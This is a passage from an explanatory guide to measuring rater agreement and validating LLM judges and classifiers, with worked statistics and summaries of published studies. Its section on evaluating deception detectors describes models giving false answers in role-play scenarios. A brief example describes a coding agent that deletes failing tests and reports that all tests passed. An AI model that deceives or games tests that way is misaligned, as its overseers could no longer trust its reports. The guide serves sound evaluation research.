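Supporters of AC1 say that kappa misleads because its chance term of 0.82 assumes two people who ignore the text and say yes to a random tenth of the replies, which nobody does. Most of the 85 joint "no" labels are probably easy replies that both raters read correctly, but kappa counts nearly all of that agreement as chance. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* explains Gwet's argument that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5. In that study, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. The three pairs without perfect agreement had kappas of 0.565, 0.600 and 0.737, and AC1 values of 0.757, 0.840 and 0.820. Pradhan and colleagues also prefer Gwet's measure for skewed ratings.

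The case for kappa is that a team validating a detector of rare behaviour wants to know whether raters can recognise that behaviour. When one rater in the example says yes, the other agrees only half the time, and AC1 barely reflects this. If each rater instead said yes to five replies, with no overlap, and both said no to the other 90, percent agreement would still be 90%. Kappa would fall to −0.05, but AC1 would rise slightly, to 0.89.

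Switching from kappa to AC1 also changes how the score should be interpreted. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the two measures' values aren't comparable, so the usual verbal grades for kappa don't apply to AC1. The comparison of personality diagnoses used those grades for both, and the pair with a kappa of 0.565 went from "moderate" to "substantial" with no change in the diagnoses.

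The same two raters could have labelled both samples in the table. If each rater mislabels 5% of items at random, whatever the true label, the two will agree on about 90% of items. Their expected kappa is about 0.81 when half the items show the behaviour and 0.45 when 5% do. Supporters of AC1 are right that the raters are no worse in the second case, but about half of each rater's yes labels are now mistakes, which makes the labels worse.

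For validation, the quality of the labels matters more, because the team will score the classifier against them. So a low kappa on a rare behaviour is a useful warning, and a high AC1 alone isn't enough to trust the labels. The most informative report gives the four counts, kappa, the agreement on yes and the sampling method. Adding flagged items, as the chat-log study did, makes the behaviour more common in the sample and usually raises kappa, so the result isn't comparable with a kappa from randomly chosen messages.

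### Where the targets come from

The most familiar scale for interpreting kappa comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Landis and Koch. They called values up to 0 poor, 0.00 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and higher values almost perfect. They acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended them as a guideline.

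Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* is stricter, advising researchers to rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.800 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.800. *Rating Roulette* (2025), which tested language models as judges, calls 0.8 the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement. *VERA-MH* (2026), a validation study of a chatbot safety test by Bentley, Belli and colleagues, used 0.70 and cited Krippendorff's textbook among its sources. An alpha of 0.77 can therefore count as substantial agreement, a pass, or grounds for only tentative conclusions, depending on which standard a team uses.

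None of these numbers reflects how much harm a wrong label would do. A team can set a more useful target based on how it plans to use the labels. Suppose half the items show the behaviour and raters make independent errors at the same rate e. Two raters then agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), and kappa is (1 − 2e)². Solving for e gives e = (1 − √κ)/2.

Rater errors also shrink the measured difference between models. If two models' true rates of a behaviour differ by 10 percentage points, a single rater will on average measure a difference of 10 × √κ points.

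| Kappa | Error rate per rater | A 10-point difference appears as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.6% | 9.5 points |
| 0.80 | 5.3% | 8.9 points |
| 0.667 | 9.2% | 8.2 points |
| 0.50 | 14.6% | 7.1 points |
| 0.40 | 18.4% | 6.3 points |

A kappa of 0.5 is enough for a team that only wants to know which of two models flatters users more, though the team will need about twice as many items to detect the same true difference as it would with perfect raters. But if the company uses a label to decide whether to suspend an account or contact a user in crisis, an error on one item in seven is far too many. For rare behaviours, how often raters agree on "yes" is a better starting point than this table, which assumes a balanced sample.

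The table is also optimistic, because raters who trained together tend to share misunderstandings and their errors are then not independent.

### Putting an interval on kappa

A kappa calculated from 100 items is only an estimate. Its approximate standard error is

SE = √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n) / (1 − p_e),

and the 95% interval is κ ± 1.96 × SE. In the example with the common behaviour, the standard error is 0.06 and the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.92. For the rare behaviour, the same formula gives 0.12 to 0.77. It treats the chance term as known exactly, and a fuller version that doesn't gives 0.16 to 0.73. On the Landis and Koch grades, that is anything from slight to substantial.

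Rare behaviours therefore need many more items. Estimating kappa to within 0.1 would take about 140 items in the common case and 830 in the rare one. A few labels can also change the estimate a lot. If each rater had instead said no to a different one of the five replies that both called yes, kappa would have fallen from 0.44 to 0.27.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend bootstrapping over formulas like this one. The procedure is simple:

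1. Draw as many items as the sample contains, at random and with replacement, keeping all the labels for an item together.
2. Calculate kappa on the new set.
3. Repeat a few thousand times. *Gold vs. Translation* used 5,000 repetitions.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the interval.

Items from the same conversation aren't independent, so the draw should be of whole conversations. Bentley and colleagues did this for 90 conversations with five ratings each and got an interval of 0.71 to 0.82. An earlier version of their paper had a narrower interval, 0.73 to 0.80, probably because it treated the ratings as independent.

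Bootstrapping fails if the raters agree on every item, because every resample then gives a kappa of 1 and the interval has no width, however small the sample.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures in language research, recommends routinely publishing uncertainty intervals, along with an analysis of where raters disagree.

### What trained raters achieve

VERA-MH, developed by the mental health company Spring Health, tests how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. A language model plays a user talking to the chatbot, and an LLM judge rates the whole conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot detects the risk and whether it guides the user to human care. In an early trial, 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations, with at least three rating each one. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports that pairs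 of clinicians gave different ratings 57% of the time, and attributes the disagreement to limited training and unclear boundaries between the answer options.

The team then rewrote the task for the later study by Bentley and colleagues. Clinicians filled in a form of 30 short questions, most of them yes/no, with the most serious failings first. A yes to any question about the most serious failings meant a rating of "high potential for harm" for that dimension, and only a conversation with no failings got "best practice". The clinicians also practised on 40 conversations over three rounds, with feedback. Six counsellors and therapists started the training, and the four who best matched an expert's ratings joined two psychologists in the study.

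Three of the six clinicians rated each of 90 new conversations. Pairs of clinicians now disagreed on 229 of 1,350 comparisons, an observed disagreement of 0.1696. The overall shares of the four ratings imply an expected disagreement of about 0.722. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.1696/0.722 = 0.765, which matches the published 0.77.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a later description of the test, credits the step-by-step questions with making clinicians more consistent. That is plausible, but the training, answer options and raters also changed, so the two studies can't show how much each change contributed. The raters all worked for Spring Health, and the selection during training favoured people who already agreed with the expert. Clinicians elsewhere, working from the written rubric alone, would probably agree with each other less.

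The overall alpha is also higher than the alpha for any single dimension, which was 0.74 for keeping to an AI's boundaries, 0.73 for confirming risk, 0.63 for guiding users to human care, 0.55 for detecting risk and 0.45 for supportive conversation. This is possible because the dimensions have different typical ratings. Within one dimension, many conversations get the same rating, so expected disagreement is low and each actual disagreement lowers alpha more. Pooling the dimensions raises expected disagreement, which raises alpha. For a separately published supportive conversation score, the relevant alpha is 0.45, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.62.

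Agreement also varied by chatbot, from 0.81 for conversations with GPT-4o to 0.73 for Gemini 3 and 0.72 for GPT-5. The intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance, but the researchers had noticed during practice that clinicians were less consistent on longer, more complicated replies. If that pattern holds, agreement measured on one model may not carry over to its successor.

VERA-MH's main LLM judge, GPT-4o, had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus. This doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a clinician, because a consensus of three people contains less random error than one person's ratings. Adding the judge to the pool as one more rater left overall agreement practically unchanged, at 0.76.

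For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to users in serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI called "fair" reliability.

That is raw agreement, and the corresponding kappa depends on what share of responses the experts considered undesirable. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if the share was half, and between 0.09 and 0.28 if it was one in five. The figures also aren't directly comparable with VERA-MH's, because the cases and rating tasks were different and OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations.

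OpenAI used the ratings to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o on 507 to 677 cases in each of three areas, and the experts found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from GPT-5. Random disagreement between experts can't easily produce a difference that large. The disagreement would matter much more if OpenAI relied on one clinician's label to decide whether a particular response was safe.

### Finding out why agreement is low

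Raters may disagree because a rule is vague, two codes overlap, a rater needs more training, or the text itself is ambiguous. Each cause produces a different pattern in the labels.

The easiest first step in diagnosing disagreement is to compare how often each rater says yes. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators had an AC1 of 0.62 on whether a text was stigmatising. In the next round, which included a new annotator, it fell to 0.22. The new annotator had labelled 66.7% of items as stigmatising, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the two returning annotators, and agreed with them barely more often than chance. If the team had looked only at the overall figure, it might have rewritten a codebook that its experienced annotators were applying reasonably well. A rater who has low agreement with every other rater usually needs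 retraining, although sometimes that rater is the only one who read the rule correctly.

If all the raters say yes about equally often but on different items, the next step is to tabulate which codes they confuse. For example, if most disagreements on a five-code scheme are between "flatters the user" and "agrees with the user", those codes probably overlap, and the team can either merge them or write a rule to separate them. Recalculating agreement with the two merged shows how much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. Merging always raises percent agreement, though, so the team should keep them merged only if the distinction doesn't matter to the study.

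A vague rule tends to produce disagreements that cluster around one kind of item. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians disagreed most on guiding users to human care, where 34% of conversations had a split rating. Across all dimensions, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. A single different answer on the form is enough to produce a disagreement that large. For example, one clinician may decide that a reply failed to offer a proper crisis resource, while another may think a passing mention was enough. The remedy is to define what counts as offering a resource.

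Disagreements that remain after the team has fixed these problems probably reflect real ambiguity. Some items have more than one defensible label, and further training on them would only teach the raters to give the same answer.

The team should calculate agreement from the labels raters gave before any discussion. Raters who talk through their differences and change their answers will agree almost perfectly, but that doesn't show they would agree on the next batch.

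### Raters' agreement with themselves

People also disagree with their own earlier labels. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes the standard check, which is to give raters some of the same items again after a delay. The team can then calculate kappa or alpha between each person's two sets of labels. The repeats should be unmarked and mixed in with new items, and the delay should be long enough for raters to forget their answers.

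Raters' agreement with themselves helps explain low agreement between them. If two people each have a kappa of 0.85 with themselves but only 0.50 with each other, they are probably applying different rules consistently, and the team can find out what those rules are. If each has a kappa of only 0.50 with themselves, the labels are mostly noisy, probably because of a vague rule, difficult items or tired raters.

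In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), the author alone labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents in which the same phrases kept recurring. Labels given to repeated phrases weeks or months apart matched more than 99% of the time. Formulaic phrases and fixed grammatical rules make consistency easy, and the author treats the figure as an upper bound on self-agreement. It does not measure whether another Latinist would have chosen the same labels.

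Judging tone is much harder. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later rescored a subset. Both changed their scores most on the texts where they had first disagreed. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's second scores correlated with their own first scores. Some of the improvement in their agreement is an artefact, because the subset included texts chosen for their large initial disagreements, and extreme differences tend to shrink on a second attempt. But the annotators also changed their scores on texts where they had originally agreed, mostly by up to 25 points.

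Labels can also change over time because raters have learned something. To look for this, *How Annotation Trains Annotators* had people label the same texts before and after a long annotation job. If raters come to agree more with each other and less with their own early labels, the early labels are less trustworthy, and the team should have the first batches relabelled before using them to test a classifier.

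## Making reference labels when raters disagree

When raters disagree about an item, the team still has to decide what to score the classifier against, and that choice can greatly change the measured accuracy. In an invented example, three raters label 200 chatbot replies for whether each one flatters the user. They are unanimous on 150 replies and split two to one on the other 50. A classifier matches the raters on 141 of the unanimous replies and the majority on 29 of the split ones. Every row below uses the same votes and classifier labels.

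| Reference | Classifier's matches | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 141 + 29 = 170 of 200 | 85% |
| Discussion or an expert reverses 10 split labels, 7 in the classifier's favour and 3 against | 170 + 7 − 3 = 174 of 200 | 87% |
| Full distribution: average share of raters who agree with the classifier | 141 + 29 × ⅔ + 21 × ⅓ = 167.3 of 200 | 84% |
| Split replies dropped | 141 of 150 | 94% |

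### Majority vote

Majority voting works well when raters make independent errors. If each of three raters mislabels 10% of items, the majority is wrong on only 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of them. A perfect classifier would then score 97.2% against the majority labels. But errors that the classifier shares with the raters count as correct and inflate its measured accuracy.

A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Two votes for "offensive" and one for "hate speech" produce the same label as three votes for "offensive", and three different votes produce no majority.

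Some teams give more weight to reliable raters. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, used the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each rater's pattern of errors and each item's likely label together. The method estimates reliability from the raters' own votes, so a rater who is the only one to read a rule correctly may lose influence.

### Discussion and expert adjudication

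*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form of discussion, in which raters explain their labels to each other and settle on one, and any label that changes counts as an error. This catches slips, such as a sentence that one rater overlooked. But a confident rater may win the argument without being right. Raters may also settle a case for reasons that aren't in the codebook, which can lower the classifier's measured accuracy. If they can see the classifier's label while they talk, its measured accuracy will probably rise just because the label influences them.

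An expert who rules only on items that split the raters costs less, but never sees the items that all the raters got wrong. Having the expert review only the items where the classifier and the raters differ is worse, because the classifier's measured accuracy can't go down. If the expert sides with the classifier on 12 of the 30 such replies in the example, accuracy rises from 85% to 91%, but nobody has rechecked the 170 replies where the classifier and the raters agreed. The expert should also review a random sample of those, without seeing either label.

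### Keeping the full distribution

A team can also use the share of yes votes as the reference, so two yes votes out of three become 0.67. Researchers call this a soft label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels on the grounds that persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity in the concept.

Soft labels lower the highest score a classifier can get. In the example, a classifier that matched every majority would agree with only two of the three raters on each split reply, for an average of (150 + 50 × ⅔)/200 = 92%. The classifier's 84% should therefore be compared with 92%, not 100%.

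Three votes also give a poor estimate of what raters in general would say. If two thirds of all raters would label an item yes, three raters picked at random will still be unanimous a third of the time. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* allows for the small number of votes by estimating the share of raters who would say yes as (k + 1)/(N + 2), where k of N raters said yes. Three yes votes out of three give 0.8 instead of 1.

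### Dropping disputed items

*Deep learning from the crowd Fundamentals of morphological galaxy classification* (2026) lists removing low-agreement items among the standard ways to learn from crowd labels. This can make sense for training data, but in a test set it removes many of the hardest cases.

In the example, dropping the 50 split replies raised accuracy from 85% to 94% without any change to the classifier. The 94% is a fair estimate for clear replies, but on a live platform there are no human votes to show which replies are clear. Dropping items can also favour the wrong classifier. Suppose a second classifier matches the reference label on 138 of the 150 unanimous replies and 40 of the 50 split ones. It is more accurate than the first on the full set (89% against 85%) but less accurate once the split replies are dropped (92% against 94%).

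*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in real data. The study had Claude 3 Sonnet decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared the model's most frequent answer with the majority of five human labels.

| Human agreement | Share of items | Model matches the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 58% | 89% |
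| Four of five agree | 25% | 78% |
| Less agreement | 16% | 61% |
| All items | 100% | 82% |

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results by level of human agreement, as this table does. Some of the model's apparent errors on disputed items may be errors in the reference labels, because two more raters could have reversed a three-to-two vote. This explanation is much less plausible for the 11% of unanimous items that the model got wrong.

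### Error and indeterminacy

Suppose a user writes that a neighbour is sending them messages through the radio, and the chatbot replies, "That sounds frightening. What do the messages say?" If the codebook defines affirming a delusion as "treating the belief as true", a careful rater could defend either label. The question presupposes that the messages exist, but it may also be a neutral way to learn more.

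Rating indeterminacy occurs when the criteria allow more than one correct label. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* attributes it to ambiguity, where raters lack context, and vagueness, where the task relies on a poorly defined concept. Rater error is different because a rater who made a mistake would normally withdraw the label after a second look.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used a second round of judgements to separate labelling errors from genuine disagreement. Four annotators first judged how the sentences in each of 500 pairs relate, choosing one or more labels per pair and writing a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they read everyone's reasons, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

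According to the first sentence in one pair, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. According to the second, they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction, then rejected that reasoning in the second round. The first sentence gives only the lowest price, so a higher price doesn't contradict it.

The annotators assigned 878 different labels across the 500 pairs. They withdrew 129 and stood by 749, or about 1.5 per pair. The researchers drew the pairs from a dataset of disputed items, so the average would be lower in an ordinary sample. A majority vote would not have distinguished the minority labels the annotators stood by from the ones they withdrew.

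### Letting raters mark every acceptable label

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how indeterminacy affects the validation of LLM judges. Most studies ask raters to pick one label (forced choice). Raters can instead mark every label that could reasonably apply (a response set).

For a yes/no question, there are three response sets: yes only, no only, and both. In Guerdan and colleagues' framework, θ is the share of raters with each set, and the matrix F gives the probability that a rater with a given set picks each option when forced to choose. The forced answers then have the distribution

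O = Fθ.

The share of raters who find each option acceptable is

Ω = Λθ,

where Λ is a table of ones and zeros showing which options each set contains.

Suppose 30% of raters would accept only yes as the label for a reply, 40% only no, and 30% either, and that those who accept either choose at random. If raters must pick one label, 45% will pick yes, although 60% find yes acceptable. A reply for which 45% accept only yes and 55% only no would get the same split. A team that wants to flag every reply for which at least half of raters find yes acceptable should flag only the first, but it can't tell which is which if it collects only forced-choice answers.

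Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task is fully specified, meaning that it tells raters what to do when more than one label fits.

The loss matters because people and judges may choose differently when more than one label seems reasonable. Suppose both would accept either "toxic" or "not toxic" for a comment. If people tend to pick "not toxic" when forced to choose and the judge tends to pick "toxic", they will appear to disagree even though they interpret the comment the same way. Another judge could match people's forced choices while interpreting the comments quite differently.

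The experiments tested nine commercial models, since replaced by newer ones, as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency, relevance and logical entailment. Each judge answered every item ten times in each format. The researchers then used various agreement measures to pick the best judge, and checked how well it matched people's filtering decisions and how well it estimated how common a property is.

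Judges picked by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than those picked using response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxicity under forced choice, but its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh. But on one of the entailment tasks, the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa was also the best at estimating how common the property was.

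These results depend on an assumption about how people would respond, because the existing datasets held only forced choices and the researchers had to simulate the human response sets. They varied β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, over the range they had measured in the judges. When β was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets. For the toxicity task, the researchers also selected comments on which raters had agreed relatively little, so the 30% gap is closer to a warning about contested material than an estimate for a typical validation study.

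Guerdan and colleagues recommend a procedure that depends on what the team can still change:

1. Specify the task fully where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable.
2. Otherwise, collect response sets from both the raters and the judge. Compare them by the mean squared error, the average over items of Σ(Ω_judge − Ω_human)², summed over the options.
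3. If forced-choice ratings already exist, collect both kinds of rating on a small subset and use it to estimate how raters resolve torn cases. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as having all the response sets.
4. If forced choices are all there is, compare the full distributions of answers instead of the majority labels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ h log(h/j), often did best, where h and j are the shares of human and judge answers for each option. It is infinite if the judge never gives an answer that some rater gave, so the shares need smoothing.

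### Cost and vague codebooks

Response sets can take raters longer and so cost more. A team could also use them to avoid fixing a bad codebook. If raters may answer "both", for example, nobody has to decide whether asking about the radio messages affirms the delusion.

Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that response sets may take more effort when there are many options, because raters have to consider each one. For yes/no questions, they think the effort could fall, since raters no longer have to choose between two acceptable answers. Adding raters probably costs more than collecting response sets. In their simulations, one to three ratings per item were too few to capture indeterminacy well, whichever measure they used. But one rating per item on a fully specified task was as good as three on an underspecified one, so a clearer rule can save money by reducing the number of ratings needed.

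The procedure also mostly addresses the worry about vague codebooks, because it puts full specification first. The share of "both" answers helps to find the vague rules. If raters mark both labels on 30% of items for one code and 3% for the others, the team knows which definition to rewrite. For most yes/no behaviours, a defined "both readings fit" option is worth the small extra effort. The option has to be separate from "can't tell", or raters will use it for items they didn't understand.

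### When the transcript doesn't contain the answer

A better codebook can't settle every label. Raters can see that a model wrote something untrue, but the transcript may not show whether it was mistaken, playing a part or trying to mislead someone, so even a label they all agree on can be wrong.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind collected cases of this kind in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. In one case from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the instructions cast the model as an agent guarding a secret facility and hiding an incident there. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it wrote the answer as a scene, describing its own posture and voice. MASK would label the answer dishonest because it contradicts the instructions. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model intended to deceive anyone,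 since it seemed to treat the prompt as a fiction exercise.

In another test, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. After MASK prompts, telling Gemini to stop roleplaying almost always made it identify itself correctly, but in this test it was very hard to get it to drop the Qwen identity. They think the prompt had changed the model's belief about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but not a lie.

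Mistakes like these in the reference labels can make a worse classifier score higher than a better one. Suppose raters unanimously label 100 untrue replies as lies, but 20 of the replies are fiction. A detector that classifies every reply correctly scores 80%, while an LLM judge that repeats the raters' mistake scores 100%.

The reference label therefore needs evidence from outside the transcript. Researchers can rerun the scenario and vary what they tell the model about its listener. If the model makes the false claim only when the listener is likely to believe it, that suggests strategy rather than a trained reflex. But changing the prompt may also change the model's beliefs or start a new roleplay.

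A stated intention to deceive in a model's written reasoning is strong evidence of deception. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence of honesty, and labels based only on stated intentions would count all unstated deception as honest. Researchers can also train a model to hold a known belief and deny it, but they must check that the training worked. Cooney and colleagues, who trained models this way for their lie detectors, point out that this check is itself a form of lie detection.

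An agent's actions can be better evidence of lying than its messages. For example, if a coding agent reports that all tests passed, a log may show that it deleted the failing ones, although the log may not show why. Without outside evidence of intent, the team should use a label that raters can verify, such as "contradicts a fact in its instructions", and shouldn't report the result as a rate of lying.

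## Comparing the classifier with the reference labels

Once a team has frozen its classifier and settled the reference labels, it can compare the two in four steps:

1. Choose the threshold on tuning data.
2. Run the classifier on the held-out items exactly as it will run in use.
3. Count its correct and incorrect labels separately for each behaviour.
4. Measure how well the human raters agree with each other on the same items.

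If the live system scores each reply once, a validation run that takes the majority of five scores will make the classifier look better than it is.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the invented detector of delusion-affirming replies scores each reply from 0 to 10, and its sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95 belong to a cutoff of 7. The tuning data also give its error rates at cutoffs of 5 and 9. In 10,000 replies, of which 2% affirm a delusion, the three cutoffs would give these results:

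| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 8 | 1,176 | 14% | 0.920 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 20 | 490 | 27% | 0.925 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 60 | 98 | 59% | 0.845 |

Balanced accuracy is highest at a threshold of 7, but it ignores prevalence and the harm each kind of error does. A better method is to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. Raising the threshold from 7 to 9 avoids 392 false alarms but misses 40 more cases, so it makes sense if that number is below about 10. Lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 catches 12 more cases but adds 686 false alarms, so it makes sense only if the number is above about 57. A team collecting clear examples for a paper might choose 9, and a service that looks for users in danger might choose 5.

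The tuning data should have the prevalence expected in use, or the team should weight them to match it. If a miss is as bad as five false alarms, the best of the three cutoffs is 9 when 2% of replies affirm a delusion, but 5 in a tuning set where half of them do.

### One table for each behaviour

A classifier that covers several behaviours needs a separate two-by-two table for each, because pooling them can hide poor agreement on one behaviour. In an example adapted from Rao and Callison-Burch, a judge applies two criteria to the same items. The first is true of 80% of the items, and the judge's kappa on it is 0.9. The second is true of 5%, and the judge's kappa on it is 0.2. The average of the two kappas is 0.55, but pooling all the decisions into one table gives a kappa of almost 0.9.

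Kappa can't measure agreement if the raters never found the behaviour. It is 0 if the classifier raises any false alarms and undefined if it raises none. Norman and colleagues describe an equivalent problem in RewardBench, a set of paired replies in which one is marked as better. The standard loading code always puts the better reply first, so the correct answer is always "A" and every judge gets a kappa of 0. Shuffling the order fixed this. For a behaviour that never appears in the sample, the only fix is to find cases of it. Rao and Callison-Burch advise reporting the counts and marking the coefficient as not available until then.

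### Coefficients that repeat each other

Validation papers often list several coefficients that look like independent evidence. On yes/no labels, the three common correlations are equal, and Rao and Callison-Burch point out that two more measures, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient, are the same number again:

φ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

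TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect flags, and TN and FN are the numbers of items correctly and incorrectly left unflagged. Kappa has the same numerator as phi, apart from a factor of 2, but a different denominator. For the 280 random messages in the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues, phi is 0.48. Kappa is slightly lower, at 0.45, because the judge flagged 17.5% of those messages, while the human majority found the behaviour in only 8.9%.

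None of these coefficients shows whether a classifier produces more false alarms or more misses. In that sample the judge had 30 false alarms and 6 misses. If those two counts were swapped and the other two stayed the same, accuracy would still be 87%, kappa 0.45, phi 0.48 and the F1 score, which is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), 0.51. But sensitivity would drop from 0.76 to 0.39, and precision would rise from 0.39 to 0.76. Readers can calculate all of these figures from the four counts, but they can't tell from kappa alone whether the published rate is too high or too low.

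### Human agreement is context, not a ceiling

A kappa of 0.6 between classifier and raters is disappointing if the raters reach 0.9 with each other, but respectable if they also reach 0.6. Both kappas must be measured on the same items to be comparable, because agreement depends on how hard the items are and how common the behaviour is.

A classifier can agree with the reference labels more often than human raters agree with each other. If raters make independent errors on 10% of items, two of them agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. A perfect classifier would match any one of them on 90% and the majority of three on 97%. A classifier that matches the majority on 88% of items therefore exceeds the agreement between two raters, but it makes about as many errors as a single rater.

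For a fair comparison, the team should measure the classifier's agreement with each rater individually and compare it with the agreement between pairs of raters. With four or more raters, the team can also score the classifier and each rater against the majority of the other raters.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, shows how much the comparison can vary by behaviour. Three LLM judges and 151 people recruited online rated chatbot replies for five traits on a scale from 1 to 5. Guardedness means being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests, and deference means staying within the request and withholding judgement. The table's first three columns give intraclass correlations for single replies. The last gives the correlation across the 25 models between the judges' average scores and people's average scores.

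| Trait | Judges with each other | People with each other | Judges with people | Judges with people, per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

On the same replies, the judges agreed with people four times as closely about guardedness as about deference. A single validation figure for the judges would have hidden this difference. The per-model column suggests that the judges are more useful for comparing models than for labelling single replies, because averaging over each model's replies removes much of the noise. On boldness, for example, agreement was poor for single replies but reasonable for model averages.

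These figures probably make the judges look better than they are. Contreras had people rate 300 replies chosen to cover low, middle and high judge scores, and a wider spread of scores usually raises agreement. The human raters, however, had only two practice items, and trained raters might have agreed with each other more. The columns for judges and people also use different versions of the intraclass correlation, so comparing traits within a column is safer than comparing columns.

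Agreement can also come from measuring the wrong thing. Verbosity was supposed to mean unsolicited elaboration, such as disclaimers and offers to continue, but the judges seem to have mostly measured length. Their verbosity scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the number of words in a model's replies, compared with 0.44 for people's scores.

### Two judges can agree and both be wrong

An LLM judge can be compared with human raters or with a second LLM judge, which is much cheaper. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) makes both comparisons on the same task. Its dataset contains 21,600 responses from 16 models to requests for help with scientific misconduct, such as inventing missing results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each response was a refusal, and three people labelled a sample of 1,000.

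The judges' kappa with each other was 0.942, and Fleiss' kappa among the three people was 0.878. Against the human majority, GPT-5.5 reached 0.857 and Claude 0.868. On these figures, the judges look more reliable than people, and they agree with the human majority nearly as well as the people agree with each other.

But the benchmark has five wordings of each request, ranging from openly dishonest to subtly dishonest to harmless, and kappa varies more between these wordings.

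| Wording | Judges with each other | Three people | GPT-5.5 with majority | Claude with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 0.875 | 0.618 | 0.616 | 0.594 |
| Overt | 0.937 | 0.898 | 0.858 | 0.908 |
| Covert | 0.846 | 0.657 | 0.545 | 0.527 |
| Most covert | 0.919 | 0.898 | 0.910 | 0.934 |
| Harmless | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.870 | 0.792 |

On the covert requests, the judges gave the same label 92.4% of the time but matched the human majority only about 77% of the time. If they agreed with each other as often in the human-rated sample as in the full set, both judges gave the label that the majority rejected on about 19% of responses. If they had made errors independently at the same rates, both would have been wrong on only 5%. Models that learn from similar text and work from the same prompt can easily misread responses in the same way, and adding a third judge wouldn't reveal it.

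The human majority may be wrong on those responses. The three people were unanimous on only 77% of the covert sample, and the judges may have applied the written rule more strictly than the people did. Someone would have to read the 37 or so disputed responses to find out. On the most covert wording, both judges had a higher kappa with the majority than the people had among themselves, which again shows that agreement among people doesn't limit how closely a judge can agree with their majority.

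The overall kappas are also higher than they would be for a yes/no question. When raters assign two labels in similar proportions, chance agreement is at least 0.5, but the published figures imply about 0.36. That fits a calculation with four labels: compliance and refusal for the dishonest requests, and helpful compliance and false refusal for the harmless ones. The type of request determines which pair applies, so raters can't confuse the pairs, but keeping them apart still raises kappa. Classifying each response only as a refusal or not would give kappas of roughly 0.92 between the judges, 0.84 among the people and 0.81 between GPT-5.5 and the majority.

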